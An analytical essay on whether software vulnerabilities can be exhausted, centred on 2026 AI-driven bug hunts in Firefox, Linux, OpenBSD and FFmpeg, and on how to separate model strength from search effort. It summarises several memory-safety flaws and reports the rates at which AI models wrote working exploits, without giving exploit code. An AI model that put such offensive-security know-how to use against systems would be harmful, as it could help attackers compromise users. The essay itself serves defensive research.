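We can't infer the number of vulnerabilities from either rate. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones. In a year, each of two searchers has a 30% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.4% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each finds 70 flaws, about nine of which the other also finds, so the rediscovery rate is 13%. Capture–recapture would put the total at about 535, but the program has 10,100. Repairing everything they found would remove about half of the easy flaws but less than 1% of the hard ones.

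Schneier observed that vulnerabilities are plentiful and that people often find the same ones, and both are true in a program like this. Rescorla similarly suggested that some vulnerabilities may be obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. In that case, human search could have used up many of the vulnerabilities that people find easily and left a large supply for any searcher that finds the rest more easily than people do.

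### What newcomers find

In bug bounty programmes, organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public programmes on the platform HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Organisations therefore gain from recruiting new researchers, who can find bugs that the established ones have missed, and researchers gain from moving between programmes. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for Brady and colleagues' view that different testers find different bugs.

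The rate of discovery still fell, however, despite the new researchers. The chance of finding a bug was roughly proportional to 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the time since the programme's launch, so it dropped to about 40% of its earlier value each time *t* grew tenfold. If discoveries followed that rule exactly, the total would grow in proportion to t^0.6, which is slower than linear growth but faster than logarithmic growth, and has no upper limit.

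We can't apply this curve directly to code that doesn't change. Companies keep changing the websites and software that their bounty programmes cover, which adds new bugs. New programmes also draw researchers away from older ones, so some of the decline comes from falling effort. The finding about individual researchers is more useful, since it describes people who reach diminishing returns on software that still has bugs for others to find. But it doesn't show how much of a newcomer's success comes from different skills and how much from extra hours of searching.

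### Can a finite program have endless vulnerabilities?

*An analysis of how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain in information systems* (Spring, 2023) addresses the question using the theory of computation instead of vulnerability records. Spring finds little theoretical support for the common assumption that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is manageably small, and no reason to doubt that the supply is practically unlimited. Spring suggests that vulnerabilities may be dense in something like the mathematical sense, in which fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two. Spring recommends concentrating on fast repairs and on systems that can withstand attacks, much as Rescorla did for different reasons.

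Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So no vulnerability scanner can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program can misbehave in a specified way.

That theorem rules out a single method for checking every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program has endless flaws. For some programs, it is easy to prove that a given kind of misbehaviour can't happen. For example, a program that prints one fixed word and stops never reads any input, so no input can make it misbehave.

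The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are far too many, since even a kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

Any single version of a program such as curl also has a finite amount of code, so it has a finite number of flaws if we count the places that need repair rather than the inputs that trigger them. In this sense, Mozilla's claim that defects are finite, which the next section examines, is correct for any single version of a program. But there can still be far more flaws than anyone could find in decades.

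Spring's conclusion is more plausible for software as a whole, because developers keep writing more of it. It can also apply to a program they keep repairing, since each repair may add a flaw. Even if a program never changes, its vulnerability count can grow if the oracle changes. When researchers invent a new kind of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, behaviour that used to be harmless becomes a vulnerability.

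## What did successive AI models find in Firefox?

Firefox is a good test of whether a better searcher can still find many flaws in code that people have searched for decades. Its developer, Mozilla, fuzzes the code, pays outsiders to report flaws and has its own team that attacks the browser. In 2026, three AI models from two companies searched Firefox, and each found serious flaws that everyone before it had missed.

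### From about 20 fixes a month to 423

In 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, according to figures Willison (2026) took from Mozilla's chart. The total for the year was 258.

The first of the three models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe first asking it to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have learned about some in training, so they asked it to look for new ones in the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a memory error there. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

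Over two weeks, the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity. Those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the other 90 or so were not security issues.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The harness ran many copies of a model in parallel and told each to look for a bug in a particular file. The model had to write and run a test case, which let the harness discard claims it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla first used Opus 4.6, then switched to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

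Two weeks later, Mozilla published a longer account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also breaks down all 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed that month. The three figures of 37 are approximate, because Mozilla gives only their total of 111 and says it was split roughly equally.

| Source | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
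|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mythos Preview accounts for nearly three quarters of the bugs. But the last two sources account for about 78, more than three times the 2025 monthly average for all sources, so Mozilla's AI harness can't explain the whole increase. Mozilla says outside reports rose markedly over the preceding months, and some of those reporters were presumably using AI too.

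The figures also count bugs fixed rather than bugs found. Mozilla may have fixed some bugs in April that were found in February or March, so the one-month jump probably makes the change look more sudden than it was.

### Flaws that had survived for 15 and 20 years

Mozilla usually keeps detailed security reports private for months after a fix, but it published 12 of these early. One describes a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for converting XML documents into other formats. XSLT's key() function looks up parts of a document in a table. In unusual cases, one call to key() can trigger another before the first has finished. If the second call makes the table outgrow its space, Firefox moves the table and frees the old memory, but the first call keeps using the freed memory. This is a use-after-free error, which attackers can sometimes exploit to run their own code.

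Another flaw had been in the code for 15 years. It involved the legend element, which labels a group of fields in a form. To trigger it, a page had to combine edge cases from distant parts of the browser. These included the limit on how deeply function calls can nest, the extra properties that scripts can attach to page elements, and the process that frees memory used by objects that refer to each other.

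Mozilla says that, in general, fuzzers miss flaws because some code is harder to fuzz. For these two flaws, a likely reason is that code coverage gave a fuzzer little guidance. Ordinary tests can run both the table lookup and the code that enlarges the table, but the flaw appears only when the two happen in a particular order. An input that meets most of the conditions for the flaw may reach no new code, in which case the fuzzer discards it.

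A third flaw is a simpler example of the same difficulty. An HTML table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit field in Firefox, which can't hold a larger number. The test case is tiny, yet Mozilla says fuzzers missed the flaw for years. Firefox runs much the same code for a table with 60,000 rows as for one with ten, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage gets little feedback that favors adding rows. A model can find the field's size in the code and write a script that generates a large enough table.

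Some of the flaws were in heavily fuzzed code. One was in Firefox's support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages, which both Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed. Others were sandbox escapes, which Mozilla describes as notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, and an escape lets an attacker get around those restrictions. In one case, an attacker who had taken over a sandboxed process could make it send any image to Firefox's privileged process for decoding. This doesn't cause a crash by itself, but it is dangerous because the image decoder might have a flaw of its own. Recognising the danger requires reasoning about which inputs the privileged process should trust.

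The two oldest flaws were in the code throughout years of human and automated search, so recent changes to the code can't explain why they were found in 2026. But Mozilla calls its selection of reports somewhat arbitrary and doesn't give the ages of all 271 flaws, so we can't tell what share were that old.

### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla ended its April announcement by saying that "the defects are finite" and that "we can finally find them all". It argued that Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities of every category and complexity that humans can, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs discovered so far. Mozilla doubts that future models will uncover forms of vulnerability that people can't understand, because it designs Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether the code is correct. It described the browser as "complex, but not arbitrarily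 complex", but acknowledged in a footnote that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to follow.

Even a finite number of defects can be too many to find. Mozilla's evidence that they can all be found is weaker than Mozilla suggests, because it concerns the kinds of flaw rather than their number. In curl, AI tools kept finding new flaws but no new kinds. People can also miss a flaw for 20 years even though it is easy to understand once pointed out, as the XSLT example shows.

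The sample is also biased, because Mozilla could judge only the bugs that its searchers had found and its checks had confirmed. Any flaws in Firefox that were too strange for Mythos Preview to find would not have been among the 271, so the fact that people could understand all 271 is weak evidence about what was left.

Mozilla was more cautious two weeks later: "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". At that point it was scanning specific files and functions, chosen using human judgement and automated signals, so it may have searched the rest of the code less thoroughly. The April announcement had also said that the work was unfinished, so the later statement was not quite a retraction.

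Some programmers objected online that Mozilla was counting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Mozilla does not usually test whether an attacker could exploit a bug. It rates memory errors as high severity based on how the program fails, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. One such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must also get past the sandbox and other defences, so the 180 high-severity flaws were not 180 working attacks. But Mozilla's rule seems reasonable if the aim is to remove flaws before anyone combines them, and the objection is irrelevant to whether more flaws remain.

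Mozilla also made a more modest argument that doesn't depend on finding every flaw. An attacker can spend months of expert work finding one vulnerability, while defenders have to protect the whole program. If finding flaws takes much less work with AI, defenders can find the ones that such an attacker would have found. This could greatly improve security even if thousands of harder flaws remain, as long as attackers aren't much better at finding flaws than defenders are.

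### What GPT-6 Cyber added

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. OpenAI says the model enabled the discovery of 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Mozilla assigned the severity ratings, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), so the count doesn't rest on OpenAI's judgement alone.

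Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously reported. Reclassifying a known bug as more severe can increase the number of high-severity flaws without anyone finding a new one, so the 30 should stay separate from the 81.

Some of the flaws OpenAI found appear in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), a security advisory from 13 October. The first 20 vulnerabilities it lists are all high-impact, and it credits six of them to Amy Burnett of OpenAI. Five of the six were in the JavaScript engine, where Opus 4.6 had begun its search eight months earlier. The advisory doesn't identify the model Burnett used or give the age of the flaws, so some may have been in newer code.

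Those six flaws were familiar types, such as numbers that overflow and errors in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code. This fits Mozilla's prediction that stronger models won't find incomprehensible new types of vulnerability.

Mozilla's monthly chart ends in April, but the number of fixes remained high in later releases. Firefox 159 came out in late October with 167 security fixes, nearly two thirds as many as in all of 2025. The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits all of them to OpenAI's tools, but the article says that those tools found dozens.

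Firefox's engineers were putting 27% of their effort into security fixes by late November, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Ajit Varma, who leads Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI is advancing fast enough for engineers to fix weaknesses before attackers use them.

### Was it the model or the harness?

The three models found 14, 180 and 81 high-severity flaws. Because much more than the model changed between searches, we can't conclude from the rise to 180 that stronger models find more flaws, or from the drop to 81 that Firefox was running out of them.

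The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer objected that Mozilla never said how many flaws its own harness had found with Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview arrived. Without that number, we are comparing Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's setup with Mythos Preview in Mozilla's more developed one. *423 Security Fixes in One Month* describes a test Ottenheimer ran to support this point. He gave a harness called Wirken to two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In two minutes and for 75 cents, they produced several findings, two of which matched bugs Mythos Preview had found.

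The test shows that some of Mythos Preview's finds did not require such a capable model, but not that weaker models could have found most of the 271. The two matches are also less impressive if the models were searching code already known to contain bugs, because choosing where to look is a large part of finding bugs.

Ottenheimer's main point still stands, and Mozilla's account partly supports it. Mozilla credits its progress to both more capable models and much better ways of using them. In earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for vulnerabilities by reading code, but they raised too many false alarms for large-scale use. Harnesses that let a model test whether a suspected flaw was real solved much of that problem. With such a harness, Mozilla was already finding an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities using Opus 4.6.

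The monthly figures give a rough idea of how large the gap between the two models might be. Mozilla fixed 76 security bugs in March. Even if Opus 4.6 found all of them in Mozilla's harness, the roughly 308 credited to Mythos Preview in April would be about four times as many. But Mozilla had also expanded the search by running many jobs in parallel, and it doesn't report hours or costs for either model.

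Extra effort could greatly increase the number of bugs found at this stage. In the fuzzing experiments, each new discovery took more effort than the last because the fuzzer was searching the same program again and again. But if a model works through a browser file by file and has searched only a tenth of the files, searching another tenth might double its finds. A fourfold increase in bugs could therefore come from a better model, from searching more files, or from both.

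The comparison with GPT-6 Cyber is even less controlled. The Opus 4.6 search lasted two weeks, whereas 何 dates OpenAI's finds to the months since April. OpenAI hasn't given a budget for the Firefox work to compare with Mozilla's. And since the model came from a different company, it may have been good at finding different flaws, whether or not it was stronger overall. OpenAI did compare two of its models in the same harness, but on Linux (see the next section).

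### The same bugs under a different count

Mozilla also changed how it lists flaws. In Firefox 150, it grouped the bugs its own staff had found under three CVEs, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. A count of CVEs would therefore show these 316 bugs as three. The groups included bugs found by fuzzing and other methods as well as by Mythos Preview.

By October, Mozilla was issuing a separate advisory for every bug. Under that rule, the same 316 bugs would have produced 316 entries, so a rise in Firefox's CVEs between April and October could come entirely from the change in how Mozilla lists bugs. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla expected a possible change in the rules for assigning CVEs. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities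 they find themselves.

The 2025 baseline depends on what we count. Anthropic says the 22 vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found were more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla's chart, however, shows three months in 2025 with more than 22 fixes. Both can be right, because Anthropic is counting reported vulnerabilities and Mozilla is counting fixed bugs.

Counts per release have also become harder to compare, because Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September and each release now covers less time. Firefox 159 had 167 fixes, fewer than the 316 internal finds in Firefox 150, but it came out only about two weeks after Firefox 158. Fixes per release could fall by half even if Mozilla were repairing bugs as quickly as before.

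### What later counts could show

Even with these problems, the results show that decades of human search and years of fuzzing had not exhausted Firefox's flaws, because AI models found some that were 15 and 20 years old. The two-week search with Opus 4.6 had not exhausted them either. Mythos Preview found 271 more within about two months, and new code is unlikely to explain most of them in so short a time. The April search probably also missed some old flaws that OpenAI later found, but we can't say how many without knowing when the 81 flaws entered the code.

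The series doesn't show that each stronger model will find more flaws than the last, or how many flaws remain. Falling totals in later rounds wouldn't prove that flaws will run out, because new code keeps adding them. Suppose Firefox has 1,000 flaws that a particular model can find. Each month the model finds 30% of those that remain, engineers repair them at once, and new code adds another 20. The model's monthly finds would fall from 300 and level off at about 20.

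The model would find 300 flaws in the first month, 216 in the second and 157 in the third. In the twelfth month it would find about 26, including 20 in code written since the search began. The monthly total would never settle at zero, even though only about 14 of the original 1,000 flaws would be left after a year. If a new model could then find another 500 old flaws at the same rate, the monthly total would jump to about 174. Someone looking only at the totals might wrongly conclude first that the search had reached a permanent plateau, and then that the supply of flaws was endless.

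The number of monthly fixes can also hide how many flaws models are finding. If models find flaws faster than engineers can fix them, monthly fixes level off at the number engineers can handle, while the list of unrepaired flaws grows. Fixes might also fall because Mozilla has moved some engineers back to other work.

The age of each flaw would be more informative than the total. If later models, given at least as much effort, find fewer and fewer flaws that were already in Firefox 150, that would be evidence that the old code is running out of flaws that such models can find. If a new model finds many more of them, the earlier searches had stopped finding flaws while many remained. Mozilla could test this by running each new model on an unchanged copy of Firefox 150 and removing known bugs from the results. It would also need to run Mythos Preview again for the same amount of time, to see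 how many of the new finds came from searching longer.

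## Is it the stronger model or the extra effort that finds more?

In the Firefox searches, the harness, budget and search length changed along with the model. To separate the effect of the model from that of the effort, testers would run two models on the same version of a program, with the same harness and budget, and change nothing else. They would run each model many times, because luck strongly affects a single run, and compare which flaws each model found as well as how many.

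They would also need to try more than one budget. The table shows invented results for a new model and an old one in two cases.

| Budget | New model | Old model, case 1 | Old model, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80 flaws | 40 flaws | 40 flaws |
| $10,000 | 120 | 80 | 70 |
| $100,000 | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| $1,000,000 | 200 | 160 | 80 |

At $1,000, the new model finds twice as many flaws as the old one in both cases. In case 1, the old model can find just as many with ten times the budget. In case 2, the old model levels off at 80 flaws, so no budget is enough for it to match what the new model finds for $10,000. A tester who tried only the smallest budget couldn't tell the two cases apart.

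A comparison on the same budget can also favour one model, depending on how the budget is measured. An equal number of runs favours a model that works longer on each run, while an equal amount of money favours a model that its maker sells cheaply. The test should also use flaws that nobody has found before, because a model tested on known vulnerabilities may remember them from its training, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

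### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

Anthropic has a test that comes fairly close to this design. It regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code. It then grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 means that the model took complete control of which instructions the program executes next. Carlini and colleagues give these results:

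| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful more |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as either older model. But with only one run per entry point, we can't tell whether more runs would have let the older models catch up. Suppose Opus 4.6 had the same 3.75% chance of causing a crash at every entry point on every run. In three runs it would crash about 760 of them, more than Mythos Preview did in one. If instead it crashed only the same 260 entry points every time, extra runs would find nothing new.

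The test also counts entry points, several of which may lead to the same flaw. Equal numbers of runs don't necessarily mean equal effort, since Mythos Preview may have worked longer on each run.

The gap at tier 5, ten successes against none, is less conclusive than it looks. A model that took full control once in every 2,300 runs would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 7,000. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would need about 23,000 runs to succeed ten times, or a little over three passes through the test. It might need far more, but its zero successes aren't enough to show that.

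In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Carlini and colleagues gave the models vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If both made about the same number of attempts, Opus 4.6 would need around 90 times as many to match that total. It might need only two or three times as many runs to match Mythos Preview on low-tier crashes. The newer model may therefore have a large advantage in exploiting flaws but a modest one in finding them.

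### From 166 Linux exploits to 948

OpenAI compared two of its models on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It was looking for flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine gain full administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 such flaws in July 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber built them for 948 in October. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says both models used the same harness.

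The budgets differed, however. The table uses figures from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cost | $513,690 | about $1.21 million |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Cost per flaw | about $3,090 | about $1,280 |

The October run cost 2.4 times as much and exploited 5.7 times as many flaws. If GPT-5.6 Sol's total had grown in proportion to spending, it would have reached about 390 with the larger budget. That estimate is probably too high, because searches usually bring diminishing returns, yet GPT-6 Cyber exploited 2.4 times that number. Extra spending is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But cost is only a rough measure of effort, since OpenAI sets the price of each model.

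The kernel also changed between the two runs. Three months of repairs had removed some flaws, which made GPT-6 Cyber's task harder, while new code had added others. New code could explain the whole difference only if developers had added about 260 exploitable flaws of this one kind every month, which seems unlikely. Most of the 948 flaws were probably already there in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol either missed them or failed to exploit them.

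Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which draws on Axios, says that the system identified 1,724 flaws, whereas Bot Mutiny says that it reproduced them. Both words fit, because to "reproduce" a flaw here means to confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it, not to find an old bug again. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a series of AI agents that first look for vulnerabilities and then validate them. Radar Digital reports that they examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines, and wrote 1,169 working exploits. Many of these exploits shared a flaw with another, so there were 948 distinct exploitable flaws.

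Other people already knew about some of the flaws, though. By the end of the ten-day project, the kernel had fixes for 61 of them, developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. According to Radar Digital, these figures partly reflect independent work by Linux developers.

The comparison between the models counts exploits, so it doesn't show how many more flaws GPT-6 Cyber found. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 of the 1,724 flaws it reproduced, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol would have ended with about 165 exploits if it had reproduced 300 flaws and exploited the same share, or if it had reproduced all 1,724 and exploited just under 10% of them. The whole difference between the models would come from finding flaws in the first case and from exploiting them in the second.

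Both the stronger model and the extra effort probably contribute. OpenAI's report concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. But the company's safety report on GPT-5.6, which predates the Linux comparison, says GPT-5.6 Sol can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, though it cannot carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A count of working exploits would therefore miss many of the flaws such a model finds.

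OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) may add a result from between the two runs. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training, found over 400 flaws that could lead to higher privileges in "a popular operating system kernel". If that kernel was Linux, the extra training may have more than doubled the number of flaws the same underlying model found. But OpenAI didn't name the kernel or give the search budget, so the extra finds could equally have come from more searching.

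Irregular, an outside company, tested OpenAI's models on a fixed set of 226 challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the challenges use real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to an exploit. A model therefore has to both find a weakness and exploit it to solve a challenge. The scores don't show whether the newer model improved at finding weaknesses, exploiting them, or both.

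### A clear jump in exploiting, an unclear one in finding

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treating the two skills separately. The review combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, and most of them measure how well models build exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), which Epoch AI calls a major advance.

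Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic were similarly worried most by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at creating exploits (quoted by skybrian, 2026, in *Claude Mythos preview*).

Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted published vulnerabilities. For 21 notable organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered the companies in its Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. The Decoder reports that several of the companies said they were finding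 bugs more than ten times as fast, but a company that searches ten times as much will also find bugs faster.

Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It suspects that the advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. One small comparison of other models fits this view. The database company Materialize uses AI to look for bugs in its own code, and its *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms because it checked more of the surrounding code, which used far more tokens.

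Fewer false alarms can increase the number of confirmed flaws even if the model flags no additional real ones. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week. It confirms 30 flaws if 30% of the reports are real, and 90 if 90% are. The number of repaired flaws would triple, even if the new model found no flaw that the old one missed.

Epoch AI's other main evidence was that Mythos found only one confirmed flaw in curl. Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools seemed to have already found everything else Mythos would have found. That may be right about this scan, but several tools had searched curl first, so the result doesn't show how Mythos compares with any one of them.

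Later AI scans of curl found more flaws, even after the August pause that had looked like the end of the discoveries. But the new finds often came with a new tool or team, so we can't tell from curl's record what the same model would have found if it had kept scanning.

### More work from the same model

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how much effort can go into one striking result. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the system about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious being a 27-year-old flaw. The flaw dates from about the start of the period covered by Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, so it had gone unfound through that whole period of human search and for two more decades.

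A similar search of the video library FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The flaws it found included one that was 16 years old.

We can't tell from either total how quickly the returns diminished. The harness first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. It then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the most promising. As with Firefox, the number of flaws found could rise almost in proportion to spending on a first pass like this. New flaws should become rarer as the search reaches less promising files, and rarer still if it goes through the files again. To measure this, Anthropic would need to run the same model over the same files several times and record the new flaws from each pass.

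OpenAI did vary the effort when it tested whether its models could turn a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into a full exploit. With a limit of 300 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI raised the limit to 600, the gap narrowed. The gap at 300 steps was therefore partly a difference in how many steps each model needed, rather than in ability.

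Repeating whole runs also helps find more flaws, as it did for most models in the Aikido experiment described earlier. A company that runs each model only once may credit the new model with flaws that a second run of the old model would have found.

### Starting at the right function

If effort matters this much, a cheaper model might also have found the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Aisle offered some evidence for this, claiming that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI.

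But recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. The OpenBSD flaw shows why. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches that the other computer hasn't yet confirmed receiving. The code checked where each confirmed range ended but not where it began. This omission is usually harmless, and causes a crash only if a single message removes the last stretch on the list and adds a new one. For that to happen, the start of the range must be below one number and above another that is at least as large. Ordinary numbers couldn't meet that condition, but these are 32 bits long and wrap around, so a start about two billion away from the expected value passes both tests.

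The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs in a search that cost $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who points a model at the right function can repeat that run without paying for most of the search.

Showing a model only the flawed function avoids most opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 80% of the time when shown that function, but also flags 5% of the sound ones. In a demonstration with only the flawed function, it looks very good. On the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms and, at best, one real find. If a person needs an hour to check each alarm, the roughly 500 hours of labour make the cheap model expensive to use.

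A harness like Mozilla's reduces this disadvantage by assigning the model one file at a time and discarding claims it can't reproduce. Anthropic's harness works similarly, so its models didn't have to search whole programs unaided either. A small model could go through the same files for less money, but its success would depend on how often it noticed a flaw and wrote an input that triggered it.

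Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini searched the Linux kernel by giving Claude one source file at a time and telling it that the bug was probably in that file. AI Beat (2026) reports that older Claude models found substantially fewer confirmed vulnerabilities this way than Opus 4.6 did. This supports the stronger model as the explanation, because every model got the same help with where to look. Without repeated runs, though, it doesn't show whether the older models were unable to find the remaining flaws or only less likely to find them.

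Older models have found serious flaws too. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes how OpenAI's o3 found a new vulnerability in the kernel's file-sharing server without tools or agent software. Heelan was already studying that component, so o3 didn't have to choose where in the kernel to look. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 also found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in code that fuzzers had tested for millions of processor hours. So when Mythos Preview finds an old flaw, the flaw's age is good evidence that people and fuzzers missed it, but not that earlier AI models would have.

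### A new oracle opens a new supply

A search can also find more because the oracle improves. *Finding Bugs* (2026), by the programmer matklad, gives a small example. For one pattern, an old version of regex, a library for matching patterns in text, matched only a single "b" in "zabb" when it should have matched the whole text. Nothing crashed, and another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

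For code like this, matklad recommends comparing the program's answers with answers known to be right, for example from a slower but simpler version. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote for the library found the bug and another, unexpected one. But matklad knew what kind of bug to expect, and acknowledges that this makes it an unfair test of fuzzing. Still, the result shows that a fuzzer may need a better check rather than more hours. The same fuzzer found nothing in the library's latest version.

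Logic bugs are hard to find because the rule that the program breaks is often unwritten. In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of four ways to find such bugs with AI models, first testing them on historical bugs and then looking for unknown ones. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the simplest methods worked best. The two most successful were having the model read the code for flaws and having it try to prove informally that the code was correct, since a failed proof could indicate a bug.

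One target was the compiler for Rust, a programming language. The compiler should reject any program that could misuse memory, unless the programmer has marked the risky part as unsafe. Anthropic asked Claude to show that it always does, and Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted such code for more than seven years.

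The study also found over 100 flaws in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Like the compiler, it is a checker that can give a wrong answer without crashing.

In this kind of search, the model is partly its own oracle because it must infer what the program should do. A stronger model may therefore recognise more wrong behaviour as well as identify more places to look. Its findings still need checking, but a counterexample makes that fairly easy because anyone can run the five-line program and see whether it reads freed memory.

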